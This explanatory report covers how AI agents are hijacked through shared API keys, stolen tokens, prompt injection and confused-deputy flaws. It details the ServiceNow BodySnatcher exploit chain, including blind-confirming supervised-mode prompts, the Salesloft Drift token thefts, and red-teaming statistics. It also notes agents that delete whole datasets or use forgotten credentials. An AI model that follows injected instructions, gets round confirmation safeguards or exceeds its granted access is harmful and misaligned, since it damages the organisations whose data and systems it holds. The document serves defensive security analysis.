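# Agent hijacking in tool-using AI systems: how shared API keys, replayed sessions and unsigned tool calls let the wrong agent act

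## How a tool call gets its identity and permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool can be almost anything that other software already operates, such as a database, an email account, a code repository or a payment service. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that the software around the model sends to the relevant system. The number of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a research review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP is an open protocol that connects AI applications to servers offering tools and data.

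Most of the systems that receive tool calls are older than agents. They decide what to allow by checking a *credential*, which is data such as a password, key or token that a caller presents to prove identity or permission. When an employee logs in with her own password, the password is fairly good evidence of who is acting. An agent often uses a credential that a company made for another program, that several agents share, or that belongs to the employee whose laptop it runs on. The service then cannot determine which agent performed an action, for whom, or on what instruction. Security engineers call this the problem of *attribution*.

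The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has used the term *agent hijacking* narrowly. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that an agent is likely to read. Here the term is broader and covers any use of an agent's authority by a party, or for a purpose, that the agent's rightful principal did not approve. A thief with an agent's stolen token can do the same damage as an attacker who plants text in an email, and the receiving service may be unable to tell the two apart.

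### One request, from the user to the service

Suppose that Maria, a customer support manager, asks her company's AI assistant to delete a duplicate record, number 4471. When she signed in that morning, the assistant's server gave her browser a *session ID*, a value that links her requests to one conversation. The server can therefore identify the deletion request as Maria's.

The software sends her sentence to a language model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call. It does not delete anything. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models. The developer's code reads the call, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then ask for another tool, and the loop goes on until the model gives a final answer or stops for some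 other reason. (For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic's own servers run the code.)

The sample call in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is a weather lookup. It contains an ID for the call, the name of the tool, and the input, which is a city and a unit of temperature. No field identifies a user or an agent. Maria's call would likewise contain the name of a deletion tool and the number 4471.

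The call gets its identity at the next step, when the assistant's software turns it into a web request to the customer database and attaches a credential that a developer stored in the software's configuration, perhaps months earlier. The model doesn't need to receive the credential, because it works only from the tool's description and the results that come back. In practice, the model and the credential are often less separate than this. An agent that can run commands on a computer can also read files on it, and *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

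The database service now has a credential, the time, a network address and a request to delete record 4471. It checks that the credential is valid and permits deletion, then deletes the record and writes a line in its log. It never received Maria's name, her sentence or anything else the model had read before writing the call. Only the assistant's own records could still hold that information.

### Keys, tokens and scopes

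A *principal* is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises. Maria's request involves several, which Surapani and colleagues arrange in layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and finally the tools. *Authentication* establishes which principal is making a request. *Authorization* decides whether that principal may do what the request asks. A service can correctly authenticate an agent and still have no grounds to authorize its request, because a valid agent credential does not show that the person behind the agent was entitled to ask.

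The simplest credential for a program is an *API key*, a long-lived secret string that identifies an account or project to a service, but not the particular program using it. Any person or program that obtains the key can call the service. According to NIST, API keys also tend to give access to everything the service offers, with no finer control over what an agent may do there. Giving an agent a key is appealing because it is often the quickest way to get a prototype running.

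OAuth, a standard for giving one application limited access to an account on another, was a response to a similar bad habit. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how people used to give their passwords to outside applications. Each application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The owner could not cut off one application without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed everything the password protected.

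OAuth replaces the password with a token and defines four roles. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She is the *resource owner*, the printing service is the *client*, and the machine that holds the photos is the *resource server*. She logs in at an *authorization server* that the photo site trusts, without revealing her password to the printing service, and approves the request. The authorization server then issues the printing service an *access token* with a particular scope and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the resource server, which validates it and returns the photos.

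An access token usually expires soon, so the client may also hold a *refresh token*, which it sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token when the old one expires. This is convenient for an agent that works overnight, but a thief who steals the refresh token and gets past any check the authorization server makes on the client can keep getting new access tokens long after the first has expired.

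The *scope* of a credential is the set of actions and resources it permits. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that the resource server should refuse a request that goes beyond the token's scope with an "insufficient scope" error. How much protection this gives depends on the service, because each service defines its own scopes. If the narrowest scope available is "write customer records", a token that lets Maria's assistant delete one duplicate record also lets it delete all of them.

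Most OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. A *sender-constrained token* works only with proof that the caller also holds a particular private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. The proof is usually a *digital signature*, a value computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

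None of this automatically prevents *replay*, the reuse of a valid credential, message or approval beyond its intended use. If a second copy of a signed message arrives an hour later, its signature is still valid. To catch the copy, the receiver must also check something else, such as a time limit or a number that it accepts only once.

### Acting as Maria or acting for Maria

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, describes two ways an agent can present itself when it works on a person's behalf. In *impersonation*, the agent receives a token that identifies the user, and the receiving service cannot tell the two apart within the limits of that token. In *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token records both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it.

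When a company installs an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account, the agent impersonates the employee by default. NIST objects to this arrangement because the agent acts with all of the employee's access, and because a record of the employee doing something no longer shows that she did it. The second problem is serious in banking or health care, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction.

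Delegation is better for attribution, but the standards support it unevenly. *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments*, by the security vendor CrowdStrike, examines the usual format for OAuth access tokens. If the authorization server issues the token to the agent, the format has no standard place for the user's name. If it issues the token to the user, a field called the client ID identifies the application, which is effectively the type of agent. A thousand employees may be running that application at once, and the client ID does not distinguish one running task from another.

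The token exchange specification defines a field for the acting party and can represent a chain of agents that pass authority along, so CrowdStrike's summary that no standard fields exist for agent, user and relationship is a little too strong. But the authorization server may choose whether to issue such a token, and the specification doesn't define how the user and the agent are related, which can vary. A programmer who sets a coding agent to work on her own repository has delegated some of her access. If an autonomous agent picks an employee's personnel case from a queue, the employee hasn't delegated any access, but the agent should still open only that employee's salary data.

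### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programmers ran into trouble with software that holds more authority than its users. The standard account, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file named STAT in the same directory. Ordinary users weren't allowed to write there, so the operators gave the compiler a permission, the "home files license", to write to files in its home directory.

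The company's billing records were in that directory too, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name SYSX, but nobody had thought of that name when the code was written, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. A check for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until the operators granted the license.

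Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it had authority from both the user who ran it and its license. When it tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and resources other than files also needed protection. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL could not supply a capability for that file.

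A program becomes a *confused deputy* when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorized to do. Maria's assistant can become one without being tricked. If an intern who may not delete customer records asks it to delete one, and the assistant uses its own key, which permits deletions, the database will delete the record. Either the assistant's software or the database could prevent this by checking the intern's permissions.

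*Prompt injection* turns an agent into a confused deputy by placing text in material it reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. CAISI traces the weakness to developers of current agents giving the model trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input. An attacker writes an email, a file or a web page that looks like ordinary material for the task but contains an order, and the agent carries out the order with its own credentials. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content from the tool end of the chain gaining the authority of the human at the top.

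The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. Developers can train models to prioritize real instructions, or mark outside text as data, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* points out that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. In SQL injection, an older attack, a website runs a visitor's input as a database command, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC considers it very possible that prompt injection will never have as complete a remedy, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reported. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

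Hardy's remedy, capabilities, therefore applies only partly to AI agents. The user at Tymshare could influence only a file name, whereas injected text can influence which tool the model calls, on what target and with what content. Capabilities would keep an attacker from directing an agent to a file the agent has no right to open, but they would not protect the files the agent legitimately has access to for its work.

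How often injection succeeds depends on the model and the attacker's effort. CAISI tested an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. In the office tasks, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while new attacks that red teamers (testers who play the attacker) designed for that model worked 81% of the time. Across five harmful tasks, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% on a single try to 80% with 25 tries at each task.

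That model is now old, and its percentages are not a reliable guide to current models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives broader evidence from a later public competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but one failure is easy to produce in so many attempts, and failure rates differed sharply between models. Still, a service cannot safely assume that a correctly authenticated agent is doing what its user asked.

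### Two agents, one key

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance describes a confused deputy whose actions may look legitimate in audit logs because they run under a trusted identity. A simple hypothetical example can show the same effect even without an attacker.

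Maria's company has a support agent and a billing agent. They run on the same servers and share one API key for the customer database, which the database lists as "crm-prod". Record 4471 is deleted. The first line below is what the database would log for the deletion. The next three show how that entry would change if the company added a separate key for each agent, then the user's name, and then a signature.

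```
14:02:07  key=crm-prod                                 DELETE record 4471
14:02:07  key=support-agent                            DELETE record 4471
14:02:07  key=support-agent  user=maria                DELETE record 4471
14:02:07  key=support-agent  user=maria  sig=verified  DELETE record 4471
```

When two agents share a key, the log line is the same whichever one deleted the record. The investigator can't tell from it which agent acted, and has to hope that one of them kept good logs of its own. The company also can't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

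Separate keys identify which agent's credential the caller used. If only that agent has the key, the key also identifies which agent acted, and the company can revoke it without interrupting billing. It does not identify the person who made the request, because the support agent may serve sixty people and use the same key for all of them.

The user's name narrows it to Maria and lets the database apply her permissions as well as the agent's, which would have stopped the intern. SC Media, a trade publication, gives a similar pair of sample entries. One records that a service account called an expenses system, and the other names the agent, the person it acted for and the account it read. How reliable the name is depends on where it comes from. If the agent's own software fills in the field, the database is relying on the agent to supply the right name, and a faulty or compromised agent can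 enter any name. A token that names both Maria and the agent and comes from an authorization server is much better evidence.

When an agent authenticates with an API key, it sends the secret with every request, so someone who intercepts it, or who works at the database company, could produce an identical request. If the agent signs its requests instead, the private key stays with the agent. The database can verify that the holder of that key signed the request to delete that particular record, and it can keep the signed request as proof. This requires the signature to cover the action, the record number and the user's name, and whether it does depends on the signing standard and how developers apply it.

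Even the last line does not show that Maria wanted record 4471 deleted. She may have asked only for a summary of her email, and one of the messages may have contained an injected instruction to delete the record. The support agent would have signed the deletion just as correctly in that case. An investigator would need her original request and the material the model read to tell the difference, and the database does not contain them.

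Guidance writers have not yet settled these questions. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked industry how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie an agent's action back to a human's authorization. The project plans a practice guide with worked examples. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), now offers a summary of the comments and invites more.

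### Four failures

The wrong action can get through in several ways, and a control that stops one may do nothing about another.

**The wrong caller holds the credential.** Someone copies the support agent's bearer token from a log file and calls the database from another country. The database accepts the call because the token is valid and has the right scope. Giving each agent its own key would make it possible to tell whose token leaked. A sender-constrained token, which works only with a matching private key, would have stopped the thief unless that key leaked too.

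**A request enters the wrong session.** This can happen even if the credential never leaves its owner. A server that groups requests by session ID alone will add a stranger's message to Maria's conversation if the stranger presents her session ID. Session IDs that nobody can guess help prevent this, as does checking on every request that the caller is the one who opened the session.

**The correct agent follows a bad instruction.** Every identity check correctly passes. Prompt injection is one cause, but this can also happen without an attacker. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may pursue its goal in an unexpected way, such as by deleting a whole dataset or using a forgotten credential that gives it more power. Narrowing the agent's permissions helps, as does checking the particular action before it happens, but better authentication does not.

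**One approval is used too many times.** Maria approves a refund of $200. The payment service makes the payment, but its reply gets lost, so the agent's software sends the request again and the customer receives $400. The agent, user and instruction were all correct, but the approval was used twice. The payment service could have prevented this by giving each approval a unique number and accepting each number only once. Asking Maria to confirm every attempt is a weaker remedy, since NIST notes that people who face constant approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

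One of these can lead to another in the same incident. For example, an agent that follows planted text may send its token to the attacker, who can then use it without the agent.

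## ServiceNow: one secret shared by every customer

ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support and human resources. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, reported that an outsider who knew the email address of any employee of a ServiceNow customer could pose as that employee and give orders to the customer's AI agents. He named the flaw BodySnatcher. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-12420.

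In a demonstration described in his write-up for AppOmni, Costello started without a ServiceNow account and became an administrator. He used a secret that ServiceNow had shipped to all its customers, and the platform then accepted his word for which user he was. He didn't have to steal a password or trick a language model. A log has the same weakness if it relies on the agent's own software to fill in "user=maria".

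### How an outside chatbot identifies an employee

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, matches an employee's message to a *topic*, a workflow for a job such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. A topic can do only what its developer laid out. A company can connect the chatbot to Slack or Microsoft Teams through the Virtual Agent API, so an employee can order a laptop from a chat window without logging in to ServiceNow.

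All these integrations send their messages to the same endpoint on the company's *instance*, its own copy of the platform. Each message carries a channel identifier, which ServiceNow uses to find a record called a *provider*. The provider determines how ServiceNow authenticates the integration and interprets the message.

An integration can authenticate with OAuth or with a simpler method called Message Auth, in which it presents a static secret. Normally that secret belongs to one customer. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) tells each customer's administrator to generate a token and enter it in the instance. The administrator can also choose a keyed hash, where the integration proves it knows the secret by sending a value computed from the secret and each message.

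This authenticates the integration, but ServiceNow must still identify the employee. In a guide to the API, ServiceNow employee Victor Chen explains that the platform authenticates the provider, and the caller then passes the user's email address in the request. If the address matches an employee's ServiceNow profile, the platform links the conversation to that profile, which the company calls *auto-linking*. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) describes Slack and Teams users as authenticated once their email address matches the one in their ServiceNow profile, with no prompt to log in.

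That can be a reasonable design if the company trusts Slack to log employees in properly, since Slack has already logged the employee in and has their email address on file. But email addresses are public or easy to guess, so an address alone doesn't prove who someone is. The design's safety depends on the integration's secret, because anyone who has it can pose as any employee by giving that employee's address.

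### From an email address to an administrator account

AppOmni traces the flaw to version 5.0.24 of Now Assist AI Agents, the application that adds AI agents to ServiceNow. That version introduced providers that let outside bots and agents communicate with ServiceNow's own agents. The providers used Message Auth with a static secret that was the same on every customer's instance. According to The Stack, ServiceNow had reused a credential from the older chatbot. Anyone who learned the secret at one company could present it to another company's instance.

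The secret alone gave an outsider little access, because Virtual Agent still treated the caller as unauthenticated. But the new providers also used the most basic form of auto-linking. When Costello supplied an administrator's email address, the platform linked him to the administrator's account and handled the rest of the conversation under that identity.

Many companies protect administrators with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and with single sign-on, which sends employees through one central login. Neither check ran here because both are part of the login process, which the attack bypassed.

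At this point Costello considered the risk fairly small. An attacker could have the chatbot pass human support staff a request that appeared to come from the administrator, say, to create an account for a contractor. But ServiceNow sends its replies to a preconfigured web address that the attacker does not control, so the attacker would never see any question the support worker asked.

Costello then looked for a way to reach the AI agents. ServiceNow had a separate API for communication between agents, which required a ServiceNow account. It converted each request into the Virtual Agent format and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue, where the request started "AIA-Agent Invoker AutoChat", an internal topic that runs AI agents. Customers could not open this topic in ServiceNow's design tool, but the Virtual Agent API would start it on request. An attacker could therefore reach it through the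 Virtual Agent API, which accepted the shared secret, instead of the API that required an account.

People who worked with the platform had generally assumed that an agent could run outside testing only after an administrator deployed it to a channel with Now Assist switched on. Costello found that the agent only had to be active and the user had to have permission to run it. The platform treated the user as an administrator.

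He still needed an agent that could do something useful to an attacker. ServiceNow installed several examples with the application, including a "Record management AI agent" with a tool for creating records in arbitrary tables. ServiceNow keeps user accounts and role assignments in tables as well, so an agent that can create any record can create an administrator. The agent had the same ID on every instance, as did the administrator role, and an attacker could prepare the whole request without ever having seen the target's system. (AppOmni's earlier research described this agent more narrowly, as able to read, create and update records in task tables and the tables derived from them.)

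Costello told the agent in plain English to create a user and give that user the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, and he confirmed both times without seeing the question. He had registered the new account to his own email address, so he used the ordinary "forgot password" process to set a password and then logged in.

### Old faults and a new tool

Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) classifies the root causes of this chain as classic application security faults. ServiceNow put a fixed password in its product, accepted an email address as proof of identity, and let unauthorized callers reach a powerful function. Snyk sells tools for finding such faults, but Costello agrees with the diagnosis, and his first key takeaway is that agents amplify the impact of traditional flaws.

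Linking accounts by email has caused vulnerabilities elsewhere too. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure software, examines a 2025 vulnerability in Sentry, an error-monitoring service for engineering teams. When someone arrived through a company's single sign-on with an email address that already had a Sentry account, Sentry offered to link the new login to that account. The code checked only that the account was a real one, which was always true, instead of checking that the person clicking "confirm" owned it.

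*AuraForge* then had coding agents write this part of Sentry. Four of their solutions checked whether anybody was logged in, but not whether that person owned the account. All four passed the test that human developers had written, because it tried the attack only while logged out. They failed a new test that tried it while logged in as a different user. Evidently, both people and AI models can easily make this mistake and miss it in testing.

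The AI agent increased what an attacker could do at ServiceNow. A Virtual Agent topic follows a fixed path, so someone impersonating an administrator through the chatbot could do only what a developer had already built. The internal topic accepted a goal in ordinary language, used a planner to break it into smaller tasks, and ran them in order. A conventional script for creating users and assigning roles would have been just as dangerous if ServiceNow had exposed one, but a general-purpose agent could do the same work without anyone writing that script.

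The agent also made the one-way channel much less of an obstacle. Its tool for assigning a role needed the new user's ID, which did not exist until the agent had created the user. An attacker issuing separate commands would have had to read the ID in a reply. Costello put both jobs into one instruction, and the agent carried the ID from the first to the second. He couldn't see the agent's requests for confirmation either, but he could predict them. He waited several seconds, long enough for the agent to reach its question, and sent a message telling it to go ahead. The same message worked for the second confirmation. Once the new account existed, he could log in normally and no longer needed the agent's replies.

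The agent asked for confirmation because its tool ran in *supervised* mode. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends this mode as human oversight for sensitive actions. AppOmni also recommended it in research published in November 2025. In that research, Costello showed that an employee with few permissions could plant instructions in a support ticket, which an administrator's agent would carry out when it read the ticket. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the planted instructions worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on.

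Supervised mode is a sensible defence against a planted ticket, because the real administrator sees the proposed action and can refuse it. It didn't stop BodySnatcher, because the platform had already accepted the attacker as the administrator and so accepted the attacker's confirmation too.

A related safeguard failed for the same reason. Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the user who started the conversation, a control that would have stopped the intern from deleting customer records through Maria's assistant. At ServiceNow, it gave the attacker an administrator's privileges because the platform had misidentified the attacker as an administrator.

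### Disclosure, and how serious it was

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. On 30 October the company deployed a fix to most of the instances it hosts, emailed its customers and published a notice crediting Costello. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the update themselves. AppOmni lists these versions:

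| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), lists 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents. It also shows that ServiceNow reserved the CVE number on 28 October 2025 but did not publish the entry until 12 January 2026. Only customers could read the October notice, which was behind a login. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that it waited to give customers with their own installations time to update. The public entry appeared two days before his post was due.

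BodySnatcher was a very serious flaw because an attacker needed no account and no help from a victim, and the same request would have worked against many companies. ServiceNow scored it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system. AppOmni calls it "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", but AppOmni doesn't compare it with any others and sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents.

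These scores rate how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has carried one out. The Hacker News (2026) and other outlets reported in January that ServiceNow had seen no exploitation in the wild, and CISA's assessment of 14 January 2026 listed exploitation as "none". This is only partly reassuring because, as Costello told TechInformed, ServiceNow's conversation logs do not show whether someone spoofed the user.

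(Attackers did exploit a different ServiceNow flaw in 2026. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Releases Security Update After Vulnerability Used to Access Customer Instances* reports that ServiceNow found unauthorized queries against tables in some customers' instances.)

Costello also told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all receive the Record management agent by default, but his technical account describes a narrower risk. The agent came with the Now Assist AI application, so customers that had never installed the application would not have had the agent. The shared secret worked where the new providers were active. AppOmni found Now Assist and Virtual Agent at nearly half of its Fortune 100 clients, so many companies were probably exposed, but AppOmni gives no total.

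### Which remedies would have broken the chain

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the providers' credentials and remove the Record management agent. Either change stops the attack Costello demonstrated, but neither prevents a caller with a valid secret from picking a user by email address. The official record mentions only "a relevant security update", so the new versions may contain other changes, but Costello regards the two he describes as point-in-time fixes. Customers can recreate the same weakness in their own integrations.

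The worst feature of the flaw was that one leak exposed every company with the new providers. A separate secret for each customer would have prevented that, but it would not have protected a company whose own secret leaked. Static secrets are common in agent software, and they leak often. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. A supplier that holds secrets for many customers can lose them all at once, as the maker of the Drift chat agent did with its customers' tokens.

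ServiceNow's keyed-hash option would have made little difference on its own. It keeps the secret out of the request, so someone who intercepts a message does not learn it. But if every customer has the same secret, an attacker who knows it can compute a correct hash for any message.

AppOmni's strongest proposal is to require multi-factor authentication when accounts are linked. Even with the shared secret and the administrator's email address, Costello would have needed a code from the administrator's authenticator app, which would have stopped the attack before it reached an agent. ServiceNow already had a way to do this, and its documentation for text-message conversations explains how to require a second factor for account linking. AppOmni warns that changing the provider's setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also run the check.

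Auto-linking, however, exists to spare employees this kind of prompt. The prompt also poorly suits the new providers' main purpose, since an outside agent working overnight may have nobody available to enter a code. A delegation token would work better in that case, provided an authorization server issued it after the user had logged in.

AppOmni proposes that companies review each AI agent before putting it into use. Such reviews would have offered limited protection against BodySnatcher. The dangerous agent was an example supplied by ServiceNow, so a review of only the customer's own agents would have missed it. A reviewer who did look at it might still have judged it harmless if nobody had deployed it to a channel, since few people knew that an active agent could run without one. Independent testing might have caught the problem, but MIT's AI Agent Index lists no third-party tests or audits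 for ServiceNow's agents.

A useful review would have to cover what the agent can do when the wrong user controls it. ServiceNow lets customers restrict who may invoke an agent, but someone impersonating an administrator passes that check. Limits on the agent itself are more robust. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* describes *role masking*, which restricts the roles an agent can use while it runs a tool. An agent barred from writing to the user and role tables could not have created Costello's account directly, no matter who was giving the orders. He could still have used it to read or change any records it could access.

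Removing unused agents would have stopped the demonstrated attack at companies that had no use for the Record management agent, but companies that used it would have kept it. ServiceNow's control panel marks an agent as dormant only after 90 days without use, so a newly installed agent that nobody uses is exposed in the meantime. An attacker who found the Record management agent missing would have had to find another powerful agent and learn its ID, which is harder when the customer built the agent and the ID differs between companies.

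Costello also rejects the suggestion that requiring every user to log in through single sign-on would have made the attacker's new account useless. The agent was working with an administrator's authority, so an attacker could have told it to turn on direct logins, or to create a new API endpoint that let anyone read and change records without logging in.

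## Salesloft Drift: a chat agent's stolen tokens used at hundreds of companies

Costello reported the ServiceNow flaw before any known exploitation. Two months earlier, in August 2025, an intruder had used the credentials of another AI agent, Drift, to copy data from many companies. Drift was a chatbot for sales teams that the software company Salesloft had acquired in 2024. Most of the data came from Salesforce, where businesses keep sales records and support tickets. Google tracks the intruder as UNC6395.

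Drift had standing permission to use its customers' Salesforce accounts. An intruder stole the tokens that granted this permission and used them to access the accounts directly. The intruder didn't need to trick Drift's language model, and none of the investigators describes a planted instruction or a conversation with the chatbot.

### Why Drift held its customers' tokens

Drift is a chatbot that talks to visitors on a company's website. Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that lost data in the campaign, says it used Drift to let visitors contact it. Companies typically connect the chatbot to other systems to track their contacts with customers (The Record, *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*). Visitors arrive at all hours, so Drift needs access to Salesforce even when no employee is there to log in.

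According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator connects Drift to Salesforce by opening Drift's settings, logging in to Salesforce and authorizing the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token, as in the example of the printing service and the photo site. Drift stores both, so Salesloft holds live tokens for every customer that has made the connection.

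The stolen tokens were bearer tokens, so Salesforce treated the thief's requests as Drift's and logged them that way. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes the thefts at two American companies that used monitoring software from the security firm Darktrace. At both, the suspicious logins involved the Drift application.

Each customer had its own tokens, whereas ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Separate tokens gave little protection because one token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, according to Google analyst Tyler McLellan in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent*.

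### From a code repository to Salesforce

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and published summaries of Mandiant's findings. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its source code. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens. According to Mandiant's final summary, the intruder also used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and stole some secrets stored as environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs.

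In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were there. According to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (2025), the extortion group ShinyHunters said that the intruders scanned Salesloft's source code with TruffleHog, a tool for finding secrets, and found OAuth tokens for Drift in it. Salesloft's account and ShinyHunters' could both be partly true if a secret in the code gave access to the tokens on AWS, but Salesloft hasn't confirmed this.

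The intruder used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's main report on the campaign. The first queries counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Large exports followed. Cloudflare's logs give the most detailed picture of how this went at one victim:

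| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a first broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users |
| 14 August, 11:09 | Checked that this was a live system and looked up the limits on API use |
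| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:23 | Logged in from a new network address |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the support cases in one bulk job |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the job |

Deleting the job hid the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Google found that the deletions at other victims had also left the logs intact.

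Google believes the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After each export, the intruder searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support tickets can contain such credentials because customers sometimes paste keys or logs into them when asking for help. Cloudflare searched the tickets stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

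The intruder seems to have tried credentials of this kind. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone at the same network address used TruffleHog to check whether a Cloudflare customer's API token worked, and it did not. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests another Drift customer as a possible source. In late August, McLellan said that Mandiant had not seen further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations, but it was then too early to rule out such use.

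### Revocation, and a wider breach

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Google saw the attacks stop. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the export, and told its customers on 2 September.

On 28 August Google reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, and on 9 August had used them to read mail in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had earlier assured customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. Larsen and colleagues now advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. At the software company Elastic, for example, the intruder did not reach Salesforce, but a single email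 account was exposed through Drift Email.

OAuth made the clean-up easier because Salesloft could invalidate the affected tokens centrally by changing its own client keys. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

The intruder may have stayed in Salesloft's systems after the tokens were revoked. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline, more than two weeks after the revocation. Foulger writes that the intruder created at least one new user account in early September, though Salesloft does not mention this in its public summaries.

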